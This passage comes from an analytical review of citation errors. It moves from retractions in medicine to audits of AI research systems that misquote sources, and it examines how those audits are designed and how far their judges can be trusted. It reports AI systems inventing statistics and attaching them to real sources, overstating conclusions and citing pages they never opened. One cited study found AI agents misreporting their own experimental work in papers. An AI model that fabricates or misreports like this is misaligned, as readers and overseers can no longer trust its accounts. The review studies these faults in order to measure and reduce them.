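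In a less encouraging study described in The Scientist, retractions and milder notices had little effect on how often clinical trials of doubtful integrity were cited. The notices appeared an average of five years after publication, when citations were near their natural peak and many authors had already used the trials. Mohasel Arjomandi's sample covers retractions across biomedicine, so it is a better guide to the usual effect of a retraction.

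Because citations decline after a retraction, the 5.4% of citations that mention the retraction is a poor measure of how many authors it influenced. Suppose a journal retracts a paper that 100 authors would otherwise have cited in the second year after the retraction. On Mohasel Arjomandi's figures, about 36 still cite it (0.47/1.3), and at Hsiao and Schneider's rate about two of those mention the retraction. The other 64 do not appear in the citation data. Many of them may have known about the retraction and left the paper out for that reason, like the silent readers of the Hawthorne critiques. Others may never have heard of the retraction and left the paper out only because it had disappeared from the reference lists they copied.

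Citations after retraction are also concentrated on a few papers. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) gives results for 397 papers drawn at random from those retracted at least two years earlier. Just over half (212) were cited a year or more after retraction. The median was one such citation per paper, but a single paper accounted for 637 of the 2,210.

Publicity makes authors much more likely to mention a retraction. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a childhood vaccine to autism is probably the most notorious retracted paper in medicine. *The Lancet* partly retracted it in 2004 and fully retracted it in 2010. According to *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, 38.2% of the works citing Wakefield's paper from 2005 to 2010 noted the partial retraction, and 71.7% of those from 2011 to 2018 noted the partial or the full retraction.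 Hsiao and Schneider's review of earlier research includes similarly high rates for two retracted Covid-19 papers (47.5% in one study), but most retractions get much less publicity than these three.

### Correcting the source or the misquotation

Retraction probably works better than a critical letter partly because it is harder to miss. Databases mark retracted papers, whereas a critical letter is a separate publication that researchers have to find. The editor's note on Porter and Jick's letter is somewhere in between. Anyone who opens the letter can see the note, but an author who copies the reference from a review will not.

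A warning on the original also leaves the misquotations in place. Porter and Jick reported what they had found in their files, and the errors were in the articles that cited them. Even retracting their letter would not have changed the text of the at least 322 articles that cited it as evidence that addiction was rare without mentioning that the patients were in hospital.

Correcting hundreds of articles in many journals is hardly practical, but it may not be necessary. In Greenberg's network, nearly all the citation paths ran through a few reviews. If citations of the 1980 letter were similarly concentrated, correcting a few widely read reviews and textbooks could reach more authors than a note on the letter itself. Leung and colleagues did not trace how the articles cited one another, so their figures cannot be used to identify those reviews and textbooks.

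## How often do AI research systems misquote their sources?

A test of 14 models, published in May 2026, found that between 23% and 61% of the leading models' cited claims failed a check against the cited page. Other audits found failure rates from 11% to 69%. Some of this spread reflects real differences between systems, but much of it comes from how the audits were done. The failure rate for one set of biomedical citations rises from 16% to 63% if partial support counts as a failure.

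### Links that work and claims that fail

Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models web search and had them write cited reports on questions from two existing benchmarks. They evaluated each pairing of a sentence with a citation. For the 11 commercial models, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the share of claims that the pages supported ranged from 38.9% (GPT-5 Mini) to 76.8% (Claude Opus 4.5), with a median of 54.1%. When a cited page is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim, a reader has to read it closely to notice.

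Newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, against 58.8% for GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, well below Opus 4.5. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 came second with 68.9%. The other three models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. They produced a report with citations for only 17% to 40% of questions, and sources supported 24% to 51% of the claims in those reports.

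These rankings may rest on only about 30 reports per model. Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 questions, but some of their success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 attempts. Those rates match 25 and 29 successes in 30 attempts. If each model wrote so few reports, a few bad ones could have moved its score by several points.

### Does more searching make citations worse?

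Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search by setting seven different limits on the number of tool calls (uses of a tool, such as a web search).

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
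| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues describe this as an average drop of about 42%, but that figure is in percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its starting score and Claude lost 28%. At every level, over 92% of links worked and over 92% of pages were relevant, so the models kept finding suitable pages.

The proposed explanation is information overload, meaning that a model mixes up facts when it has to combine them from many pages. This is plausible, but the starting scores may come from very few claims, because a model with two tool calls cannot cite many pages. Onweller and colleagues do not report the number of claims. If 11 out of 14 claims were supported, the score would be 78.6%, but with so few claims the true rate could easily be anywhere from 52% to 92%. Chance can't explain GPT-5.4's fall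 to 17%, but it makes the size of the first drop uncertain.

The counting rule could also produce part of the decline. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues count it as the source for every preceding sentence in the passage that has no citation of its own. If each citation supports only the sentence it follows, half of the claims in a two-sentence passage would pass, but only one in six would pass in a six-sentence passage. So if deeper searching led the models to write longer passages between citations, their scores would have fallen even if they used each source as accurately as before.

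In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied a related fault: conclusions stronger than the evidence cited. Among reports by the same system, this fault had almost no correlation with the number of documents cited (0.03). They did not vary the amount of searching experimentally, and a model could draw sensible conclusions while citing the wrong pages for individual facts. Both results could therefore be right, but the harm from deeper searching needs a second test before anyone treats it as a general rule.

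### Unsupported statements and one-sided answers

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine public systems, with results as of 27 August 2025. It used GPT-5 to judge whether the listed sources supported the statements in each answer, making about 80,000 comparisons. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement. A statement counts as unsupported only if no source on the system's list supports it, whether or not the system cited that source for the statement.

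| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements with no supporting source | One-sided answers to debated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| You.com Deep Research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 69.7% |

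Narayanan Venkit and colleagues summarise citation accuracy as 40–80%, but GPT-5's ordinary search mode scored below that range. Their text gives 40.3% for Gemini, while their table gives 50.3%. The three other products they tested, which give short answers from a web search, scored 40% to 68%.

The figures for unsupported statements are hard to reconcile with the rest. Perplexity's average report had 30 statements and about six citations, of which three or four were accurate. The judge considered only about seven of the 30 statements relevant to the question, and found support for 2.5% of those, or one statement in every six reports. Nearly all of Perplexity's accurate citations would then have to belong to statements the judge considered irrelevant. Citation accuracy is the safer figure because it doesn't depend on judging relevance.

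One-sidedness is closer to citation bias, as in the reviews that cited only the Oslo trial, than to quotation error. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested AI systems for it on 168 debated questions, calling an answer one-sided if it did not contain statements both for and against. A single opposing sentence was enough to pass, yet even the best system failed more than half the time. But the questions were leading. One was why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels, and a person might also have answered it by listing only reasons. The test also doesn't measure whether the evidence on the two sides is equally strong.

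In June 2025, *DeepResearch Bench* found that Perplexity's system cited more accurately than OpenAI's, but two months later *DeepTRACE* put OpenAI's well ahead. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time of the second test, which may explain the change. In the June test, Gemini's reports had by far the most citations that counted as effective, about 111 each, but Perplexity's had a higher share of accurate citations.

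### Biomedical citations

The largest biomedical audit found much lower failure rates. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) asked three open-weight models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) unsolved biomedical questions and gave them tools for searching databases such as PubMed. In results published in June 2026, 0.7% of the models' 4,863 citations led to no existing record. A language model then judged the remaining citations, mostly from the title and abstract of the cited work. It rated 37.4% of the sources as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partially supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it.

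In one of the unsupported cases, a model reported that a Covid-19 vaccine had remained about 91% effective but gave the PubMed number of an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right, and the model had named the correct trial in its text. A medical auditor would still class this as a major error, similar to the one an author makes by revising a sentence and leaving the old reference in place.

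The pooled rate of 15.9% mostly reflects DeepSeek-V4, which supplied 72% of the citations and had a rate of 13.1%. The rate was 20.2% for Qwen3.6 and 56.7% for GLM-5.1, though GLM-5.1 supplied only 97 citations. The unweighted average across the three models is 30%. Jeong also had a language model write reference answers as background for the grading. Nearly all the papers cited in those answers existed, but about 74% did not support the claims they were cited for, so Jeong refused to use the answers as a standard of correct citation.

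The evidence on deep-research products in medicine comes from much smaller tests. *Deep Research Agents*, a March 2026 review by Wong, Ong and colleagues, describes a study published in September 2025 in which Keplinger and co-authors had five systems write a dermatology literature review. More than half of the cited statements by OpenAI's Deep Research contained at least one inaccuracy or misrepresentation, often a subtle one. The study covered only one review topic, and the figure includes minor errors because a single wrong detail was enough for a statement to count.

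Wong and colleagues also mention a study with better results, in which OpenAI's Deep Research and xAI's Grok 3 had a citation precision above 90%, though still below that of human reviewers. Wong's team also checked a table of evidence on cancer immunotherapy that OpenAI's system had produced for them in under eight minutes, and found all of its content and citations accurate. This is only one table, but it shows that the system can complete a short, well-defined task without errors.

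### The newest models

In the most recent large study, from October 2026, Singha Roy and colleagues measured how much AI research reports overstate their conclusions. They collected about 125 reports from each of seven systems, including OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 and GPT Luna 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and extracted about six or seven main conclusions from each report. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched all the documents cited in the report for supporting evidence, while another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge compared the conclusion with both sets of evidence and scored it from 1 (no overstatement) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

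| System | Scored 3 or higher (materially overstated) | Scored 4 or 5 (severely overstated) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 24.8–27.4% | 1.2–2.8% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 22.7–31.6% | 1.9–4.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.7–54.0% | 2.7–8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.1–59.5% | 5.4–9.1% |
| DR Tulu | 58.8–68.5% | 7.1–13.1% |
| QUEST | 55.2–73.0% | 11.6–23.0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85.0–93.4% | 22.5–35.4% |

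(The ranges cover four sets of questions. DR Tulu and QUEST are open-source systems.)

For every commercial system, less than 2% of conclusions scored 5, a score that includes conclusions with no basis in the cited documents. The systems most often erred by leaving out conditions or conflicting results, much as medical authors left the hospital setting out when citing the 1980 letter on addiction. These figures are not rates of quotation error, because the judge checked only each report's main conclusions and compared them with everything the report cited. A correct conclusion that cited the wrong page would therefore pass.

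Singha Roy and colleagues also found that Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, which resembles citing a paper without reading it. Yet Luna overstated its conclusions less often than most of the other systems.

*Verifiable by Construction* (September 2026) asked models to back clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Claude Opus 5 supplied a quotation that passed a word-for-word check for about 98% of its claims, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for all of them. The older GPT-4.1 Mini did so for 34% of its claims under the strictest way of matching quotations to claims. These results show that current models can copy a passage accurately when asked, but a genuine quotation may still fail to support the claim beside it.

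In November 2026, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* reported a test in which Claude, Codex and Google's NotebookLM reviewed a literature of 102 articles. Human reviewers found no invented references in the outputs they scored, but they found seven quotations that NotebookLM had altered, and wrong titles and page numbers in other outputs. One quotation attributed to an article came from a referee's comment on it.

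AI agents also write papers about their own experiments, and they can misreport their own work. *Beyond fabrication* (October 2026) checked whether the numbers in such papers could be traced to the underlying work, and 38% of these checks failed. It also compared each paper's description with the code. That check never failed for GPT-6 Astra, but failed 16% of the time for GPT Sol 5.6, 28% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 56–84% for six other agents. This suggests that some newer models report more faithfully, at least about their own work. Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of how accurately GPT-6 Astra cites other people's work.

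### Partial support and multiple citations

The failure rate in Jeong's data depends heavily on the definition of failure. It is 15.9% if only citations with no support count as failures, and 62.6% if those with partial support count too. Jeong had another model re-examine a sample of 25 partially supporting citations under a strict yes-or-no rule, and it rejected ten. On that basis, Jeong puts the upper bound of the failure rate at about 25%.

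Averages can hide the difference between partial support and no support. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores full support as 1, partial support as 0 and no support as −1. A report whose citations all give partial support therefore averages 0, and so does a report in which half the citations give full support and half give none. *CompareDR* (November 2026) keeps the categories separate. Its judge must choose between supported, partially supported, contradicted, not cited and insufficient material, and must not treat a page that failed to load as a contradiction. It must also decide whether the claim is true, as a separate judgment.

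Studies also differ in how they score sentences with several citations. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) counts one error for each source that does not support the claim it is attached to. A claim with five citations, only one of which supports it, therefore adds four errors. If one source supports the first half of a sentence and another supports the second half, as in the cycling example from Liu and colleagues, this rule would probably count two errors, while Liu and colleagues' rule counts none.

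For three systems tested in 2025, Wang and colleagues found an average of 13 to 33 unsupported claims per report in broad information searches and 44 to 68 in market analyses. They also cite an average of 91.9 errors per report as evidence of unsupported claims, but that total includes dead and irrelevant links. These counts can't be converted to error rates without the number of citations, since 68 errors would be 17% of 400 citations but 68% of 100.

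### Which text does the judge compare?

The auditor also has to decide how much of the report each citation covers. *Verifiable by Construction* measured the effect of this choice by letting each citation apply to progressively more of the surrounding text. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the share of claims with a citation rose from 48% to 86%. For models that cite nearly every claim, such as Claude Opus 5, the choice made almost no difference (98% either way). Applying each citation to more sentences can therefore make a report look better cited but, in an audit like that of Onweller and colleagues, less accurate.

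Judges don't always see the whole source. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters, perhaps 800 words, when they tested relevance. They do not report cutting pages for the factual check, where it would do more harm because a judge might reject a correct claim whose evidence came later on the page. Jeong's judge would miss a finding that appears in a paper's full text but not in its abstract. When Jeong repeated the check with the full text of 149 papers, the failure rate was 16.1%, almost the same as before, but with a sample that small the true rate could be several points higher or lower.

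Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left out sources they could not open, about 15% of the total. Hirsch and colleagues had annotators check the report's sentences against the system's own notes instead of the web pages, so a sentence that accurately repeated a mistaken note would pass.

### How judge error distorts the rates

Changing the language model that judges the reports can change the result more than changing the research system. On *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark built by Perplexity, Perplexity's own product came first, and its reports scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as judge. The same reports scored 50.4% with GPT-5.2 as judge and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These scores measure overall quality, and citations count for only a small part of them, but the problem applies to any judgement a language model makes.

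The ranking of systems was not quite stable across the three judges, though *DRACO* describes it as stable. OpenAI's o3 system beat Claude Opus 4.5 by five points when Gemini was the judge and lost to it by nine when Claude was. Replacing the Gemini judge with the Claude judge raised the scores of the two Claude models by 10 and 12 points, and raised no other system's score by more than five. One would expect this if the Claude judge favoured writing like its own.

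Judges disagree even more about individual passages. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), two judges applied the same rules of sound reporting to the same reports. One flagged 62–75% of the items, depending on the system, and the other 39–63%. Their median kappa for individual rules was only 0.16.

Judges and humans agreed more closely on the narrower question of whether a source supports a claim. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between their judge's labels and human labels on 100 checks. In *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), the judge and human raters agreed on 80% of such decisions.

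Jeong compared two model judges from different companies and found a kappa of 0.755, slightly above the average for medical auditors (0.73), although the judges gave different overall rates (15.9% for the first and 10.6% for the second). When people without medical expertise checked some of the same decisions, agreement was much lower (kappas of 0.29 and 0.51), and they flagged fewer errors.

Random mistakes by a judge don't simply cancel out. Suppose a judge is right with probability *a*, whether or not the source supports the claim. If the true failure rate is *t*, the measured rate *m* is:

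m = t × a + (1 − t) × (1 − a)

With a judge that is right 80% of the time, a true rate of 10% produces a measured rate of 26% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). Most of the flagged claims would then be correct ones. A true rate of 50% stays at 50%. Judge error therefore makes good systems look worse than they are, and narrows the gap between good and bad ones. Anyone who knows *a* can reverse the calculation:

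t = (m + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

### Can these rates be set beside medicine's 17%?

Jeong's 15.9% is better compared with medicine's 8.0% rate of major quotation errors, because Jeong counts only sources that do not support the claim at all. On that basis the models did worse than people, with a rate 1.3 times as high according to one judge and twice as high according to the other. The 16.9% from the medical audits is closer to Jeong's figure, but it covers every kind of quotation error, so the similarity does not show that machines and people misquote equally often.

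| Audit | Unit | Who judged | Failure rate | Closest medical figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues, May 2026 | sentence paired with a citation | unnamed language model, adjusted after human review | 23–61% (commercial models) | 17%, all errors |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, August 2025 | statement paired with a citation | GPT-5 | 21–69% (systems in the table above) | 17%, all errors |
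| Jeong, June 2026 | citation of an existing record | GLM-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.7 | 16% or 11% | 8%, major errors |

None of the matches in the last column is exact. The medical total includes some correct secondary quotations, which a language model would usually pass because the cited page contains the claim. Medical auditors also tended to be lenient about references that only illustrated a point, whereas the judge in Onweller and colleagues' audit had to fail any claim it was uncertain about. These differences make it harder to tell from the rates how much more often AI systems misquote sources than people do.

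The units also differ. A medical auditor reads the text to decide which claim a reference belongs to, while Onweller and colleagues' software assigns citations to sentences by position. Some of the failures may therefore be sentences that the citation was never meant to cover. Suppose half of the pairs were mismatched in this way, and 70% of them failed, compared with 20% of the rest. The overall failure rate would be 45%, close to the median for the commercial models, even though the rate for correctly matched pairs would be near medicine's.

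Judge error matters most for the best systems. Claude Opus 4.5 had a measured failure rate of 23.2%. If the judge was right 90% of the time and erred equally in both directions, the true rate was about 16.5%, about the same as in medicine. If it was right only 80% of the time, the true rate was about 5%. The median commercial model had a measured rate of 45.9%, which the same corrections lower only to 45% and 43%, so this kind of judge error cannot explain its high failure rate.

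The medical rate needs a similar but smaller correction. Pairs of medical raters agreed on about 92% of quotations, as expected if each rater was right 96% of the time and their mistakes were independent. A measured rate of 17% would then mean a true rate of about 14%. Raters who settled their disagreements by discussion probably made fewer mistakes, which would put the true rate closer to 17%.

A typical commercial model in early 2026 probably misquoted its sources more often than medical authors do, though the best model may have been about as accurate as they are. The conclusion about the typical model could be wrong if most of the failures came from how citations were assigned to sentences. Published tests of models released since then measure overstatement and verbatim copying, so they don't provide a rate to compare with medicine's.

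### What a fair comparison would need

People and systems would have to answer the same questions, using the same papers and a similar length limit. *DeepScholar-Bench* comes close to this design by comparing AI-written accounts of earlier research with those that researchers wrote for their own papers. The human texts cited an average of 23 different works, compared with 6 to 18 for the AI systems, so the number of citations would still need to be more equal.

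Audits of quotation errors in medicine sample published articles, which co-authors, reviewers and editors have had a chance to correct, whereas an AI report is usually a first draft. A fair study would compare AI reports with human drafts, or have an editor revise both first.

The raters should be specialists who read the full sources and don't know who wrote each text. Two of them would judge every quotation independently, first marking which words the citation is meant to cover. They would record major errors, minor errors, secondary quotations and missing citations separately.

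Such a study would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between major error rates of 8% and 12%, researchers would need about 880 quotations from each group if errors were independent. But errors within a report are probably correlated. With 40 quotations per report and a modest correlation of 0.05, researchers would need about 2,600 quotations from each group, or 65 reports from people and 65 from each system.

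An easier first step would be to run an AI judge on quotations that medical auditors have already graded. If the judge flagged far more errors than the auditors did, researchers would know that part of the apparent gap between human and AI error rates came from the judge. They could also estimate the judge's accuracy on supported and unsupported claims separately, and use those estimates to correct the error rates for AI reports.

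## At which step does an AI system change what a source said?

In AI-Q, the deep-research system with the most detailed results, most errors in the finished reports arose at the last step, when the orchestrator wrote the report from its notes. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were missing or mismatched citations, and the rest were statements that its notes did not support. Hirsch and colleagues found this in August 2026 by testing the components of three systems one at a time. Their method works well for finding lost citations, but it is less likely to catch a claim that keeps its citation and becomes broader or more certain than the source.

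### Testing one component

An auditor who compares a finished report with its cited pages can find an unsupported claim, but can't tell which component introduced it. Hirsch and colleagues compare what each component wrote with the material it received. They treat that material as correct, so a component passes if it repeats an earlier mistake.

The test takes one sentence at a time, with GPT-5 mini as the judge:

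1. The judge copies out the passages in the component's input that support the sentence. If these passages do not fully support it, the error is a "hallucination".
2. The judge sets aside any passages that have no citation. If the others no longer support the sentence, the error is "uncited input reliance".
3. The judge looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is an "uncited output".
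4. The judge keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these do not support it, the error is "insufficient citations".

The test stops at the first error, so a sentence gets only one label. AI-Q's reports contain examples of all four errors. The orchestrator wrote, without a citation, that Berkshire Hathaway expected to keep most of its major holdings whatever their price, although the researcher's note had cited the company's 1992 letter to shareholders (uncited output). It took figures on central banks' reserves from a note that cited one World Bank document, but cited a different one (insufficient citations). A sentence about machine learning for investment portfolios relied on an uncited passage in the notes (uncited input reliance).

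"Hallucination" here means that a component went beyond its input, which is not the same as a quotation error. In the example, the orchestrator described a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for safer food and added points that were not in its notes. Some of those points do appear in the article it cited, which may have been in the model's training data. A reader who checked the citation might have found nothing wrong with them.

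### Which components make the most errors?

Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 questions and tested up to ten sentences per component for each question. The third system, TrajectoryKit, has the same main components as AI-Q and MS-Agent but runs on a smaller model.

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summaries of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
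| Summaries of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's draft | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

(Share of the sampled output with an error. AI-Q's planner had an error rate of 22.0%.)

Components that combined several pages made many more errors than those that worked on one page at a time. Summarising one page is the step most like a medical author quoting a paper they have just read. MS-Agent made one error in 110 such sentences, far below the 17% error rate for quotations in medicine. The comparison favours MS-Agent, because the judge was more lenient about minor errors than medical auditors are.

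The table doesn't cleanly compare summarizing one page with summarizing several, because the model and the scoring also differ. AI-Q gets its summaries from Tavily, a commercial search service that uses a different model to condense the top three results for a query. Researchers in AI-Q also attach citations to individual sentences. In the other two systems, each note has a single list of sources, which Hirsch and colleagues treat as the citation for every sentence. This makes citation errors harder to find in those notes and may explain part of the gap between 70.8% and the two lower figures.

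### Following an error back to its origin

An error in a researcher's note does no harm if the orchestrator never uses the note, so Hirsch and colleagues also worked backwards from the finished reports. They took sentences whose citations did not support them and tested the orchestrator first. If it had made an error, they attributed the sentence to it and stopped. If not, they tested the component that had written the supporting passage, and continued back until they found an error or reached the original web page.

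Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the traced errors began with the orchestrator, 14.8% with a researcher and 0.4% with the searcher. In MS-Agent, 52.6% began with the orchestrator and the rest with the reporter. In TrajectoryKit, all began with the orchestrator.

AI-Q's researchers made errors in 70.8% of their sentences, but only 14.8% of the errors in the reports were traced to them. One reason is that many of their sentences never reached a report. Another is that the trace works backward from the report and stops at the first faulty component. If a researcher makes up a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors to which the orchestrator contributed, and a perfect orchestrator would not have prevented all of them.

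AI-Q and MS-Agent also made different kinds of error. In AI-Q, 48% of the orchestrator's errors were uncited outputs, or about 41% of all errors in its reports (0.48 × 0.847). An audit modeled on those used in medicine would miss all of these. In MS-Agent, 99% of the orchestrator's errors involved citations, partly because some reports cited the system's internal notes by code number. This is an extreme form of secondary quotation, since nobody outside MS-Agent can open its notes.

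In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and attributed it to a real source.

The judge's errors make these shares less reliable. Its labels matched the final human verdict on 76% of 50 sentences, all from AI-Q, and it chose the same supporting passages as the human annotators for 75% of the relevant sentences. To trace an error correctly to a researcher, the judge must assess the orchestrator correctly and then the researcher. If each assessment independently has a 76% chance of being right, both will be right 58% of the time. If the judge wrongly flags the orchestrator, the trace stops there. The judge's errors therefore tend to shift blame towards the orchestrator, whose 84.7% share is probably too high.

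### One claim from search to report

One AI-Q report discussed the US Space Force's plans for the region between the Earth and the Moon. The searcher's summary stated that a new office would share tracking data with NASA and allied countries, and that a recent engine test had confirmed that the data would go into joint databases. None of the summarised pages contained these commitments.

A researcher then wrote in its notes that the office would put the data into joint databases, and cited two news articles that the searcher had supplied. The orchestrator wrote that public reporting indicated "plans to integrate tracking data" into shared databases, and cited three real articles, none of which contains the claim.

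The orchestrator's sentence matches the notes, and the notes match the summary, so only comparing the summary with the web pages reveals the error. A reader who opened the articles would find what Greenberg calls a dead end, but could not tell where the claim came from. The case is also unusual, since only one error (0.4%) began with AI-Q's searcher.

AI-Q changed the wording in the opposite direction from citation transmutation, turning an invented fact into a plan. The final version sounds more careful than the first but is no better supported.

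In another case, a researcher made up a procedure for resizing a group of Google's cloud servers on a schedule, including commands that don't appear in the cited manual. The orchestrator reduced this to a general remark about scheduling and kept the citation. This made the error harder to detect, because an engineer who tried the invented commands would soon discover it, but the general remark contains no commands to test.

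A third case closely resembles authors copying references from one another. A researcher took two percentages about pension funds from other documents, but it cited an OECD report that did not support them. The orchestrator copied both the figures and the citation.

### Tracing errors in commercial systems

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the visible steps of six deep-research systems, including those of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. They chose 100 questions likely to cause errors, and a quarter of the questions had no answer, so the error rates they reported describe hard cases rather than normal use.

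Between 10% and 15% of the systems' claims had no support in the pages they had retrieved. Another 7% to 21% cited the wrong page even though the system had retrieved one that supported the claim, an error much like that of a medical author who mixes up references while revising. These wrong citations made up between a third and two-thirds of the claims that the cited pages did not support, depending on the system.

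Zhan and colleagues also looked for errors that led to later ones, linking two claims if the later one followed from the earlier. In OpenAI's and Google's systems, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the work. The researchers conclude that early mistakes make later steps more vulnerable.

That is plausible, but more of the work also follows an early error, so more later errors can be linked to it. If errors occurred evenly throughout the work and each later error were linked to a random earlier point, about 70% of the links would begin in the first third, even if early errors did no more damage than later ones. Only 0.2% to 1.8% of the actions the systems planned were based on an earlier false claim.

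The systems also seemed to neglect findings that appeared in only a few of the retrieved passages. Zhan and colleagues grouped passages with similar content. Among the most relevant groups, the systems used nothing from 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. This would matter for research on disputed claims, since the data against the claim in Greenberg's network came from only six papers. But a larger group is more likely to have at least one passage used by chance. If every passage had a 5% chance of use, a system would use nothing from 90% of groups with two passages and 74% of groups with six.

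### Does a stronger model make fewer errors?

AI-Q runs its orchestrator on GPT-5.2 and its researchers on Nemotron Nano 30B, a much smaller model. Hallucinations made up 31% of the orchestrator's errors and 79% of the researchers' errors. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 for its orchestrator, GPT-5 mini for its reporter and researchers, and GPT-5 nano for its searcher. Hallucinations made up none of its orchestrator's errors, 78% of its reporter's and 92% of its researchers'.

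Hirsch and colleagues think the orchestrators hallucinated less because they ran on stronger models, but they did not test this. A test would require running one system several times with different models in the same role.

Their results partly test whether the task matters. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, for every step, yet its error rate rose from 14.9% for summaries of one page to 50.0% for notes and 92.5% for the final report, so the model's strength can't explain the rise. In MS-Agent, the weakest model made the fewest errors because it had the easiest job. The task therefore seems to strongly affect how often a component errs, while the model may have more influence on whether the component invents a claim or mishandles a citation. Zhan and colleagues report that the failures they found persisted when they substituted a stronger model.

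All these models are older than the best ones available at the end of 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the component tests with newer models.

### Two fixes for AI-Q

AI-Q's snippets were its most reliable output and its researchers' notes were the least reliable, so Hirsch and colleagues removed the notes and gave the orchestrator the snippets that the notes had cited. Separately, they kept the notes but added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without citations. They tried both changes on 50 questions.

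| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 |
| Snippets in place of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 |

(The figures after ± are standard errors, in percentage points.)

Recall rose by about five percentage points, which Hirsch and colleagues describe as substantial. The standard error of the difference is between five and six points if the results are independent, so chance alone could easily produce such a gain. The evidence that snippets improved precision is stronger but not conclusive, with a gain of 6.5 points and a standard error of 3.6. Every version answered the same questions, so comparing the scores question by question might have given a clearer answer. A score for overall report quality barely changed.

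The added instruction changed the kinds of errors more clearly than their number. Uncited outputs fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation errors overall fell only from 70% to 60%, so the share of the other two kinds of citation error must have risen from 22% to 47%. The orchestrator apparently replaced many missing citations with incomplete ones. The citations may not have become worse on average, since precision rose slightly.

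Replacing notes with snippets is like requiring a medical author to write from the paper instead of from someone else's summary of it.

### Notes written from other notes

A November 2026 experiment gives a reason to expect that going back to the original material would help. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), language models had to work out the hidden rules of 56 small text games. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one round each, and each inherited only a 300-character note from the previous agent.

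All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight agents, the chain had reached the level that the single agent reached after about four rounds. Liu then let each agent consult the full record of earlier rounds when it wrote its note, while the next player still received only 300 characters. In the games with the greatest loss, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss, at least for the stronger models. Summarising earlier summaries was therefore a bigger problem than the short length of the notes. Telling the agents to record their evidence, or to keep a list of what they had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference.

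This fits the medical evidence that authors report a paper less faithfully when they also cite an intermediary, though that effect was tiny. The loss in research reports may not be the same size as the loss in the games. The players had to discover rules that took several rounds to see, and Liu argues that an agent can't pass on what it hasn't understood. By contrast, a research agent usually has to repeat a finding that someone has already written down.

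### Summaries broader than the study

A system can also change a claim at the easiest step, when it summarises a single paper. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the 200 abstracts and 100 full articles they summarised. They looked for three ways in which a summary can widen a conclusion:

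- It drops a limit on who or what the finding covers, so that a result in some patients becomes a statement about patients in general.
- It moves the finding from the past tense to the present, so that a treatment that "was" safe in a trial "is" safe.
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

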